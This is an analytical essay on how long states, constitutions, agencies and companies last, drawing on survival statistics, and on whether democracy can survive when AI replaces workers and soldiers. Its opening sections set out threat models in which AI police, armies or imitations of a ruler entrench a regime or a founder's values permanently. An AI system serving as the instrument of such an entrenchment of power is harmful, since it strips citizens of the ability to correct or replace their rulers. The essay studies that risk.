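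Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, so an institution would have to move into space to last longer. One that had halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave. It might also meet a stronger alien civilisation. Apart from that risk, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Their more cautious estimate is a chance of at least 20%.

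A more immediate danger is that the founders get their instructions wrong. The US Constitution of 1787 required the return of people who had escaped slavery by fleeing to another state, but many northern officials and juries refused to cooperate. A police force of AI systems that followed the drafters' instructions would have returned everyone it could find.

Founders could reduce this danger by making an institution stable against everything except a few sources of change they approved of, such as voting or moral reflection. They could also secure the institution for only a few decades at first, and add more protection as they became surer of their values. But a ruler could use the same gradual approach. MacAskill imagines leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". By the time anyone noticed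 that the regime had become permanent, it might be too late to stop it.

### Protecting a democracy or a tyranny

Stalin died in March 1953, and that same month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to train an AI to closely imitate him and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. In that case, no successors would have taken over. A later tyrant might not need to frighten people if he could design the minds of new citizens to approve of him.

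A democracy could use the same methods to protect elections. Its AI soldiers could refuse to help anyone cancel a vote, and its courts could follow the rules regardless of who was in power. Voters could still change taxes, leaders and most laws. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. In both cases AI systems guard a stored set of aims, but the aims differ, and so does the public's ability to change them.

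One argument for giving democracy this kind of protection early is that a society with a fixed chance each year of falling into a permanent state will almost certainly end up in one eventually. At a risk of 1% per century, the chance of this happening within 10,000 years is 63%. The risk could fall over time, though, because a country with many independent centres of power might become harder to capture.

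Hanson objects that a central authority strong enough to stop others from locking in their values could lock in its own. MacAskill himself describes a "lock-in paradox", in which a society has to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. An AI army that protected elections would also need a definition of a fair election. By 2250 it might have to decide whether copies of a person get one vote or many, and none of its soldiers would change sides if it decided wrongly. Voters would also have to trust the people who wrote the army's first instructions, because a hidden exception in the writers' favour would let them carry out the kind of coup the army was supposed to prevent.

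## How long states, constitutions, laws and companies have lasted

Researchers have measured how long institutions last when people run them, but no institution has yet had guards who never die or change sides. Estimates of a typical lifespan range from about a decade for a listed company to about two centuries for an empire. Part of that gap exists because researchers counted different events as endings.

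### Premodern states and empires

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an empire had roughly a 0.5% chance of ending in any given year, regardless of its age.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) reports a similar result for a larger list of 168 empires. Their average life was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the median of about 207 years (0.69 times the average) expected under a constant hazard. A statistical test also found no significant departure from a constant hazard, although Ciliberti points out that this does not prove the hazard was constant. The test was also lenient, because he had estimated the average from the same data.

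By contrast, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that among 324 premodern states spread over five thousand years, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. An article on Resilience quotes them as finding this in both databases they used, Kemp's and Seshat (a large collection of data on past societies).

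A state's risk of ending rose with age and then levelled off, so a few states lasted far longer than the rest. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so almost nobody lives much beyond 100. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may have weakened through environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or rulers who took too much from their subjects. One of the team, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, thinks droughts and other disasters were often just triggers, and that their effect depended on how healthy the society already was.

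The two findings may be closer than they look. If risk rises and then levels off, lifespans are distributed much as they would be under a constant risk, but with fewer early endings. That difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 41 empires, and perhaps in one of 168. The lists also cover different things, since a state counts as an empire only after it has conquered its neighbours. On balance, Scheffer and colleagues have the better evidence about states in general. If they are right, having survived two hundred years is no reason to expect a state to last.

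All these results depend on how historians divide up the past. Kemp, a co-author of the 2023 study, left about thirty polities out of his dataset, including the Papal States, the Maya and Venice, because he doubted that they were states or could not date them well enough. Ciliberti's list includes Venice, at just over a thousand years. It also counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but each Chinese dynasty separately. Those dynasties seldom lasted more than 300 years, but a historian who counted imperial China as one state could say it lasted more than two thousand.

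The same difficulty arises when we apply these rates to a modern country. The French state is 68 years old if it began with the Fifth Republic, and more than a thousand if it began with Hugh Capet. If it is 68, its most dangerous years are still ahead, according to the results of Scheffer and colleagues.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, offer one explanation of why large states might age. They tracked how much territory fourteen empires held, from the early Islamic Caliphate to Nazi Germany. In their model, territory grows each year at the rate

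r × (1 − exp(αt))

where t is the number of years since the empire's peak, and is negative before it. Long before the peak, the exponential term is close to zero and the empire expands at rate r. The term reaches 1 at the peak and goes on rising, so the empire then shrinks. Roman and colleagues interpret this term as the growing burden of administration. Britain's Colonial Service had about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 and nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. They put its growth at 5–7% a year, close to the 7% a year at which the burden grows in the model that best fits the British Empire.

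The curves fit well, but all fourteen empires had declined, so the sample could not show whether some large states avoid decline. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some sudden losses that they considered artefacts of record-keeping, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did declare independence in 1822. The Colonial Service kept growing after the British Empire had started to shrink, partly because Britain was spending more on developing its remaining colonies. If administrative costs do weaken large states over time, AI that made administration cheaper could slow the process, but it would not by itself help with inequality or environmental damage.

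### States since 1816

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses a narrower definition in *State Death* (2007), under which a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. A revolution or a new dynasty therefore does not count.

About half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 have since disappeared, many of them small German and Italian states that larger neighbours absorbed. The average hazard was just under 0.4% a year, about the same as for Ciliberti's empires, but the losses were not spread evenly. Until 1945 the world lost a state roughly every three years. Since then conquest has almost never eliminated one. North Vietnam's defeat of South Vietnam in 1975 is the main exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition restored it within months.

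Fazal attributes much of the survival of states to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported after the Second World War. If she is right, a state's chance of survival depends heavily on what other states will tolerate, and could fall if the norm weakened. Russia's attempt to annex parts of Ukraine is a serious test of the norm.

The norm protects a state's existence more than its ability to govern. Somalia had no effective central government for most of the two decades after 1991, yet it remained a member of the United Nations. Under Fazal's definition, a state would also count as alive if it kept its foreign ministry but its parliament no longer decided anything, which is the kind of decline that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

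### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to trace every national constitution in force since 1789 except the United Kingdom's. They counted a constitution as ended when a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. Of 792 constitutions, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

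Half of constitutions end by age 18, about 7% end before age two, and only 19% reach fifty. The median lifespan in the book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), is surely nineteen years, although the publisher's page says nine. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois gives nineteen in an almost identical sentence, and that figure fits the earlier paper. The summary of the book's *Conclusion* (2012 online edition) also says that predicted life expectancy matches the nineteen years Thomas Jefferson had proposed. Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next, and had calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead in nineteen years.

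A half-life of nineteen years means that, on average, about 3.6% of the constitutions in force end each year, roughly seven times Arbesman's rate for empires. Elkins and colleagues give a mean lifespan of 32 years in western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country.

Negretto (2011), in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, reports much longer mean lifespans of 76.6 years in western Europe and 28.7 in Latin America. But he also counts an average of 10.7 constitutions per Latin American country since independence. Dividing the time since independence by that number gives about 17 years, so his means are probably averages of each country's average, which a few very stable countries can raise a lot. In both studies, however, constitutions last a little over two and a half times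 as long in western Europe as in Latin America.

Age seems to be a better sign of survival for constitutions than for states. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, an extract from the 2009 book posted on the law blog I-CONnect, reports that the risk of replacement peaks when a constitution is about fifteen, then falls steadily until it is fifty. The 2007 paper had found two peaks, near ages ten and thirty-five, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but in both accounts the risk is lower at fifty than at its peak. Elkins and colleagues suggest that people come to understand an old constitution better and to expect one another to defend it. The fragile constitutions may also have already gone, as in Ord's mixture of fragile and sturdy institutions. Even a very old constitution can end, as Sweden's did in 1974 after 165 years.

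The death of a constitution can mean a great deal or very little. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features, such as which rights they protect. A new constitution's features had a correlation of 0.53 with those of the one it replaced, whereas an amended constitution had a correlation of 0.98 with its earlier self. Replacement therefore usually changes a lot, though there are exceptions:

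- The Dominican Republic stayed authoritarian through most of its 29 constitutions.
- South Korea has rewritten its constitution from top to bottom by amendment, which by this definition does not count as a death.
- Chile kept the constitution that General Pinochet introduced in 1980 after it returned to democracy, with large amendments.

Only about half of all constitutional replacements came within three years of a change of regime, so a long list of constitutions is not always a sign of political upheaval. Some governments have ignored a constitution without suspending it, and Elkins and colleagues still count such a constitution as surviving.

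### Laws that outlived their states

Scholars in Constantinople finished compiling Roman law for the emperor Justinian in 534, after the western half of the Roman Empire had fallen. Around 1100, teachers in Bologna began lecturing on the collection, and courts in much of Europe came to rely on it when local law didn't cover a case. Courts in parts of Germany did so until a national civil code took effect in 1900, nearly 450 years after the Ottomans ended the eastern empire. The drafters of the French Civil Code also took much of their contract law from Roman sources.

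Laws can outlast the company that introduced them. The Dutch East India Company brought Roman-Dutch law to the settlements it governed at the Cape and in Ceylon. The Netherlands replaced this law with a Napoleonic code in 1809, but courts in South Africa and Sri Lanka still apply parts of it, more than two centuries after the company's charter lapsed.

India's colonial penal code also lasted through several changes of ruler. Thomas Macaulay led the drafting in the 1830s, when the English East India Company still governed the country. The code was enacted in 1860, took effect in 1862 under the Crown, and stayed in force for 77 years after independence. A new code replaced it on 1 July 2024 but kept most of the old offences, often in nearly the same words. Pakistan and Bangladesh still use versions of the 1860 code.

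New rulers have a practical reason to keep old law. They need courts that can settle debts and punish theft from the first day, and the judges and lawyers already know it. This gives some support to Hanson's and Assadi's expectation that law would carry on if power moved to AI. But in each of these cases the new rulers relied on human judges, who would have had to learn any replacement. An AI system could learn a new code quickly, so this reason for keeping the old one would be weaker.

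These codes are also famous because they lasted. France's revolutionary penal code of 1791 was in force only until 1810, and few people outside legal history have heard of it. We cannot calculate a half-life for legal codes without a full list that includes the forgotten ones.

### Public agencies and international organisations

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 agencies inside US government departments in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. The agencies disappeared at a rate of about 0.3% a year, which implies a half-life of around 200 years, similar to that of empires.

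David Lewis reached a very different conclusion in a 2002 article on what he called the myth of agency immortality. He found that 62% of the agencies the US federal government created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. If the government created agencies at a steady pace and their risk of ending was constant, that risk would be nearly 5% a year, and their half-life would be about fifteen years.

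Much of the difference probably comes from Kaufman's method. He compared two dates, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between them, such as the Works Progress Administration (1935–1943). Many of his 175 agencies were already well established at the first date. He also counted an agency as surviving if it changed its name or moved to another department, though another researcher might count some of these changes as endings. Lewis's estimate is a better guide to a new agency's prospects. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure, which suggests that a body set up to supervise AI would be most at risk when a party that had opposed it took office.

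International organisations close less often, but many stop doing anything useful. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray examined international economic organisations, most of them regional trade bodies. About 90% still existed, but only 52% were working. The other 38% were what she called zombies, which still held meetings and employed staff but made no progress towards their goals.

### Companies

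Daepp and colleagues found that listed companies had a half-life of 10 to 12 years, which was about the same in every business sector. The risk of a company ending through a merger stayed roughly constant as it aged, and so did the risk of it ending in other ways. Companies that were larger when they joined the stock market tended to last longer.

Each company's lifespan started when it first reported sales in the database, not at its founding, so a company that was privately owned for thirty years and then on the stock market for ten had a lifespan of ten years. Companies that left the stock market without merging or going bankrupt made up 15% of the deaths, though some of them presumably stayed in business.

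A constant hazard also gives poor predictions about very old companies. Using a rounded rate of 10% a year, Daepp and colleagues calculated that of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. At their better estimate of 5.8% a year, about 900 would reach 200. But several companies have lasted for centuries, and neither rate would let any company come close to the age of Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder that reportedly dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. A small group of companies, many of them family businesses that never listed on a stock market, must face much lower risks than the rest.

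### The chance of lasting thirty more years

If an institution has a constant hazard rate of λ per year, its chance of lasting another thirty years is exp(−30λ). That chance is very different for empires, constitutions and listed companies.

| Institution | Hazard a year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 30 more years | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient empire (Arbesman) | 0.5% | 139 years | 86% | The date historians give for its end |
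| National constitution (Elkins and colleagues) | 3.6% | 19 years | 34% | Replacement outside its own rules, or suspension |
| Listed company (Daepp and colleagues) | 5.8% | 12 years | 18% | No further sales reports |

The order of these lifespans is plausible, because a state often outlives several constitutions and a constitution usually ends when its state does. The sizes of the gaps mean less, because a company that merges on good terms is counted as having ended, just like an empire destroyed by invaders.

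If we counted only the 8% of company deaths that were bankruptcies or liquidations, the hazard for listed companies would fall from 5.8% to a little under 0.5% a year. Their chance of lasting thirty years would rise from 18% to about 87%, close to the 86% for ancient empires. This overstates companies' durability, since some of those that merged or left the stock market were already failing. But much of the original gap between companies and empires comes from how an ending is defined.

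The rate for empires is also too high for modern states if we define an ending as Fazal does. At 0.5% a year, about one of today's roughly 195 states would end every year. The actual rate since 1945 has been far lower.

Anyone forecasting whether an institution will survive AI would first have to decide which kind of ending matters. A citizen who wants the courts to keep working may not care whether the constitution is replaced. An investor may welcome a merger that ends the company. A pensioner cares much less about a change of government than about whether the payments continue, which none of these three rates measures.

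### The cases that left no record

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. It affects most of these studies to some degree and usually makes institutions look more durable than they were.

Daepp and colleagues found signs of survivorship bias in their own data. Hardly any companies in the database died before about 1970, and every company already listed in 1950 lasted at least 19 years, probably because the compilers filled in the early decades later and left out companies that had already disappeared. The bias had little effect on the results, since the estimated half-lives changed by less than two years when Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis using only data from 1975 onwards.

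Nobody can repeat the analysis for ancient states, because the missing ones left few inscriptions or none. These gaps could also distort estimates of how risk changes with age. Suppose 1,000 states all had a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, so that about 221 of them ended within fifty years. If half of those 221 left no trace, historians would know of only 889 states. They would calculate a hazard of about 0.27% a year for the first fifty years and 0.5% after that, so the constant risk would appear to nearly double with age.

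Missing records of short-lived states could explain some of the rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the risk rose over a state's first two centuries, and a state that lasted 150 years would usually have left some record. The bias is probably smallest for constitutions. Governments publish them and record when they take effect, so even one that lasted a few months tends to appear in the archives.

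### Whether old rates apply when AI moves quickly

These rates changed a good deal even before modern AI. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War but only 12 years afterwards, and the decline remained when they allowed for other risks. Over roughly the same period, states became far less likely to die. An average over two centuries can therefore be much too high or too low for the next thirty years.

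Institutions may fail at higher rates than in the past if their risk of failing depends on how much changes rather than how many years pass. If AI compressed ninety years of ordinary change into thirty, and every risk tripled as a result, the chance of lasting those thirty years would fall to 64% for an empire, 4% for a constitution and 0.5% for a listed company. Elkins and colleagues similarly argue that a constitution that is hard to amend may do well while technology changes slowly but badly when it changes fast.

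But many of the things that end institutions would not speed up in this way. Better software does not make droughts more frequent, and elections keep to their timetable. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. Those articles dated quickly, but the constitution ended because Germany lost a war. The company data are also evidence against a simple link between technological change and how long companies last. Between 1950 and 2009, technology changed much faster in some business sectors than in others, but companies in all of them had about the same half-life. However, most of those companies still needed human workers and customers, so the data cover only fairly ordinary kinds of fast change.

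Constitutions may give the earliest measurable sign of a change in how long institutions last. About 190 are in force, and if each had a 3.6% chance of ending in a given year, about seven would end each year, or about twenty in three years. If AI doubled that risk, about forty would end in three years, which would be hard to explain by chance. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a wave of wars or coups. State deaths are now so rare that even a tenfold rise could take years to detect.

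## Whether democracy depends on governments needing their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think governments answer to their citizens largely because they need citizens' taxes, work and cooperation, and that democracy would survive in name only once AI supplied these. Others point out that rich, long-established democracies have almost never failed, and they expect AI to make these countries richer. The two views lead to opposite forecasts for an old, wealthy democracy in which most people no longer have work.

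### Why an elite would share power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) ask why any elite would give the vote to people who would use it to tax that elite. They start from citizens' ability to threaten strikes, riots or revolution. The elite can respond with force, offer concessions such as higher spending, or give up power. It usually loses least by offering concessions, but these often fail because the threat is temporary. A lost war may allow citizens to organise this year, but by next year the elite may be secure enough to take its concessions back. Citizens who foresee this have no reason to accept a promise. Voting rights are harder to take back, so they make future redistribution more believable.

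Suppose that in some country the elite receives 60 units of income a year and the citizens receive 40. The army has just lost a war, and the citizens could overthrow the elite this year only. Everybody looks ten years ahead. Without a revolt, the citizens would receive 400 units over the decade. A revolt would give them the whole economy but damage it so much that it produced only 50 a year, or 500 in total.

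The elite could hand over its entire income for this year, which would raise the citizens' total to 460, but the citizens would still do better by revolting. A promise of 15 a year for ten years would raise their total to 550, but the elite would have no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed. If the citizens had the vote, they could collect the 15 every year through taxes. They would then prefer democracy to revolt, and the elite would keep 450 of its 600.

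Whether the elite agrees depends on how much repression would cost. Suppose that crushing the revolt would cost the elite 120 in lost production, because workers would be on strike, in prison or dead, and another 80 for soldiers and damage. The total of 200 is more than the 150 the elite would lose to taxes, so it grants the vote. AI could change either part of the cost of repression.

| Situation | Lost production | Soldiers and damage | Cost of repression | Cost of sharing power |
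|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elite needs workers and soldiers | 120 | 80 | 200 | 150 |
| Machines do the policing | 120 | 10 | 130 | 150 |
| Machines do the work | 0 | 80 | 80 | 150 or more |
| Machines do both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 150 or more |

Either change alone would make the elite choose repression. Sharing power may also become more expensive when machines do the work, because voters without wages would probably want more than 15 a year. In the formal model in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), greater inequality raises the tax that the majority votes for.

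A much richer elite might be more willing to share, because it would have more to lose if repression failed. If AI raised its income tenfold, to 6,000 over the decade, a 10% chance of losing everything would cost it 600 on average, so it would rather pay 150 than take that risk. But if voters wanted a quarter of its income, as in the original example, democracy would cost it 1,500 and repression would again be cheaper. Greater wealth therefore helps democracy only if the percentage of the elite's income that voters ask for is lower than the elite's percentage chance of being overthrown.

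Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups against existing democracies in the same way. Voters can promise lower taxes to an elite that is planning a coup, but they can raise taxes again once the danger has passed. Coups are more likely in recessions, when there is less production to lose. In an economy that ran on AI, a coup might hardly interrupt production.

The model fits some histories well, such as Argentina's. Men there gained an effective vote in 1912, and the country then moved in and out of democracy until 1983, with coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. But *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012) examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over redistribution in only a little more than half of them. The political scientist Daniel Treisman has argued that rulers often bring about democracy by mistake, while trying to prevent it. An elite with better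 advice from AI might make fewer such mistakes.

### What has predicted survival

*Democratic Resilience in the United States* recounts Przeworski and Limongi's 1997 finding that no democracy had failed in a country richer than Argentina was just before its 1976 coup. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), which they wrote with two colleagues, estimated that a democracy could expect to last about 8.5 years where income per person was below $1,000, and about 100 years where it was between $4,000 and $6,000. These lifespans imply yearly risks of failure of about 12% and 1%.

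Older democracies also seem more likely to survive. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik, 2015) found that a democracy's chances of survival improve sharply after about twenty years, mainly because the risk of a military coup falls. It found no similar fall in the risk that an elected leader would dismantle democracy from within, which is now the more common danger. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) attributes 76% of breakdowns since 1972 to elected leaders and 23% to coups, based on ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights.

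Treisman used income, age and other predictors to estimate the risk that democracy would fail in particular countries. Leaving aside foreign occupation, he found no democracy that had failed with an income above about $26,000 a head, or after more than 52 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 a head and a much longer history of elections. Based on Polity, a widely used index, he estimated its chance of ceasing to be a democracy at 0.04% a year, while Germany's in 1932 was 115 times higher. The published version of the paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), also concludes that an American breakdown is extremely unlikely.

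The precise figure deserves little weight, as Treisman warns. A constant risk of 0.04% a year would mean a half-life of about 1,700 years, and no modern democracy is anywhere near that old. His estimate using Freedom House's ratings was 0.6%, fifteen times as high. The model is more useful for ranking countries by risk, and it did reasonably well at identifying those whose democracies failed in the years after its data ended.

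The average democracy faces a much higher risk. Treisman counted 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 using Polity's definition, and 40 using that of V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden. With about 90 democracies in a typical year, the annual risk was 1.3% or 2.3%, which gives a half-life of roughly 55 or 30 years. Even 30 years is longer than the 19-year half-life of constitutions, partly because a democracy can replace its constitution and remain a democracy.

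### The decline since 2021

V-Dem asks experts to score countries on hundreds of questions. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The best estimate has fallen from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87. The number of liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the government and protect civil liberties, has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31.

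For the first time in over fifty years, the United States is not one of the 31. Its score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in 2025, the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's American data, which begin in 1789. The score for how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, although Congress kept its legal powers. Scores for elections held steady, but V-Dem reassesses those only in election years, so the 2025 figures still describe the 2024 election.

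Other experts see a partial recovery since then. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 568 political scientists gave American democracy an average of 60 out of 100 in July 2026, up from 53 in April 2025. Asked what kind of system it now was, 55% chose free elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks.

This is consistent with Treisman's estimate, because V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy. According to Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, he considered an erosion in the quality of American democracy quite plausible but a breakdown very unlikely. He later told Gultasli, in the interview *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, that nobody could yet tell whether the present strain would pass. If V-Dem's scores are roughly right, a democracy's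 wealth and age protect its elections better than its checks on a president. This matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect parliaments to lose influence while elections continue, a change that a count of breakdowns would miss.

Most Americans still had jobs in 2025, and the government still needed their taxes, so the American decline is not evidence that AI was responsible. A legislature can evidently give up much of its influence for ordinary political reasons, which makes any additional effect of AI harder to identify.

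### Money or the people who earn it

Treisman's results suggest that AI would make democracy safer if it raised incomes and changed nothing else. Under Polity's definition, they imply that a country with twice the income of another has about a 35% lower risk of breakdown, so tripling income per head would roughly halve the risk.

One reason Treisman gives for the link with income is that educated, skilled and well-connected people are better able to monitor their leaders and resist a power grab. Nearly every rich democracy in the data earned its money through the work of such people. The data therefore cannot show whether democracy was safe because these countries were rich or because employers and governments needed the people who made them rich.

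Oil helps to separate the two explanations because it can make a country rich without much work by its citizens. A state that lives on such income, called a rentier state, has less need to tax them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income. He thought oil money let governments tax lightly, buy support and pay for more soldiers and police. He also found some evidence that oil wealth failed to bring the education and new kinds of jobs that usually come with growth, which supports the idea that work matters as well as money.

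In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed this. They argued that many oil states were autocratic before anyone found oil there, so differences between those states and other countries may not be effects of oil. They instead compared each country with its own past, using records from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

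Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a larger share, and oil began to hinder democracy. Treisman's results fit this reply only loosely. Higher oil and gas income was associated with a greater risk of democratic breakdown in the Freedom House data, which start in 1972, but the longer series showed no statistically significant link.

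On balance, the evidence suggests that oil money has helped autocratic governments stay in power since the 1970s. The evidence that oil destroys democracies is weaker. By one of Treisman's measures, democracy in Venezuela lasted 51 years before it failed in 2008, even though the country had relied on oil money for decades.

### What Norway can show

Oil income alone does not destroy an established democracy. Norway gave all men the vote in 1898 and women the vote on equal terms in 1913, decades before companies found its first large oil field in 1969. More than half a century after that discovery, Nord and colleagues rank Norway among the three most democratic countries in the world, while the Gulf monarchies are among the most autocratic.

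However, Norway's government never stopped depending on its citizens. Most adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes. Parliament puts the state's oil revenue into a fund invested abroad and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, which pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget. Politicians who neglected schools or hospitals would damage the economy that pays for the rest of the budget.

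Norway also already had strong parties, trade unions and courts when it decided what to do with its oil money. This is encouraging for countries that are democratic when AI income arrives, provided they make similar decisions while voters still have influence. Norway's example does not show that voters would keep their influence if the fund paid for everything and machines did the work.

The Gulf states are closer to that situation, since foreigners do much of the work there and oil pays for much of the government. Their rulers still spend heavily on citizens. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on wages, housing and other benefits. It also sent troops to help Bahrain's monarchy suppress protests. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the spending was a concession and the deployment was repression, with no transfer of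 power. The spending also suggests that people can keep some influence because they could cause unrest, even when the state does not need their taxes.

### Soldiers and the vote

Governments have needed citizens as soldiers as well as taxpayers. Swedish reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", and Sweden introduced universal conscription in 1901 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1909. Britain extended the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after many had fought in the First World War without being able to vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-old men for the Vietnam War.

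Military service has often failed to bring political rights, though. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but kept a voting system that favoured rich taxpayers until 1918. Many Black Americans fought in the Second World War and then returned to southern states that prevented them from voting until the 1960s. A government that needs soldiers may grant them rights, but it may also just force them to serve. People have also gained rights without being expected to fight, as women in New Zealand did when they got the vote in 1893.

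The end of conscription is more relevant to AI. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result, which suggests that people can keep a right after the original reason for granting it has weakened. But both governments still needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and volunteer soldiers. AI could remove all these needs at about the same time.

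Another reason the end of conscription is an incomplete test is that volunteer armies still consist of people who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

AI income could resemble oil income because, as Drago and Laine argue, it could grow without the government investing in most of its people. It could also come from a small number of sites owned by a few companies, which would make it easier to collect than taxes from millions of workers.

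Oil states nevertheless depend on people in ways that AI states might not. Iranian oil workers went on strike in 1978, cut production to a fraction of its normal level and helped bring down the Shah. He had oil money and a large army, but he needed people to operate the wells. If AI could run the wells, the tax office and the police, someone who studied only the ordinary behaviour of oil states would underestimate the danger from AI.

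Other differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. Governments usually own the oil under their land, but private companies own most advanced AI. Andersen and Ross's findings suggest that oil strengthens rulers most when its profits go to the state. If AI's profits stayed with rival companies, a president might have no independent source of money to rule with, though the government could become dependent on the companies instead. An AI company can also build its next data centre in another country, whereas an oil field cannot be moved.

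The starting point is also different, because most of the governments that gained control of large oil revenues in the 1970s were already autocratic. The United States, which has the most valuable AI companies, has a long history of elections, so Norway may be a better guide to its future than Saudi Arabia. But the US score on V-Dem has fallen recently, so the country may meet the change with weaker checks on its president than it had a few years ago.

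### What would decide the matter

Guyana offers a small test of whether income alone makes democracy safer. Its income per head has more than quadrupled since it began producing oil at the end of 2019. Nord and colleagues class it as a democracy, but close to the line between democracy and autocracy. The link between income and democratic survival suggests that its democracy should become more secure, while Ross's work suggests that it should come under greater strain. One country cannot settle the question, and Guyana's government still needs people as soldiers and officials. But it would be useful to know which forecast proves more accurate there and in other countries with sudden resource wealth.

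Researchers could also add labour's share of national income to models like Treisman's. Suppose two democracies are equally old and earn $80,000 a head, but wages make up 60% of income in one and 20% in the other. The second should be in more danger if democracy is protected by governments needing their citizens, but the two should do about equally well if wealth and habit protect it. Too few rich democracies currently have very low labour shares to make the comparison, but AI could soon produce some.

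Fair elections alone would not show that democracy had survived. Legislatures would also have to keep investigating governments (V-Dem already scores this), and voters would have to keep winning concessions from the owners of AI. The strongest evidence that democracy can survive without governments needing their citizens would be a country where both continued through several changes of government after most people had stopped working.

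It would also matter whether that country's army and police still relied on people who could refuse an order. If they did, Kulveit and colleagues could fairly call the country's success only a partial test of their theory, because it would not show what might happen once the army and police no longer needed such people. If machines did most military and police work too, and the government still left office after losing an election, that would be strong evidence against their theory.

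## What has kept social safety nets in place

If AI took over most jobs, far more people would live on public payments, which would need to outlast changes of government and perhaps of political system. Germany's old-age insurance has paid pensions under an emperor, a republic, a dictatorship and foreign occupation, although the support it gave pensioners changed a good deal over that time.

### German pensions under successive governments

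Otto von Bismarck's government introduced disability and old-age insurance in 1889. According to the Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck*, he wanted to keep workers productive and to head off calls for socialism. The law passed by only 20 votes, with the labour party against it. Employers and workers split a contribution of about 2% of wages, and the government covered roughly a third of the total cost by adding a fixed sum to each pension. Pensions began at age 70 and came to about 28% of an average wage, because the law's designers meant them to top up the earnings of old people who still worked.

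The Committee on Economic Security's *Financial History of the Workers' Invalidity, Old-Age, and Survivors' Insurance of Germany*, written for the Americans designing their own pension system in the 1930s, follows the German scheme through its first 44 years. By 1913 the insurance offices had saved about 2 billion marks. They put more than half their reserves into war loans, and after the inflation that ended in 1923 only 15.5% of their pre-war capital was left. From 1922 pensioners had to prove need, like applicants for poor relief. The insurance survived only in name for about two years, because its main promise had been a pension as of right. The government restored that right in 1924, and from 1925 it again credited contributions made before the war.

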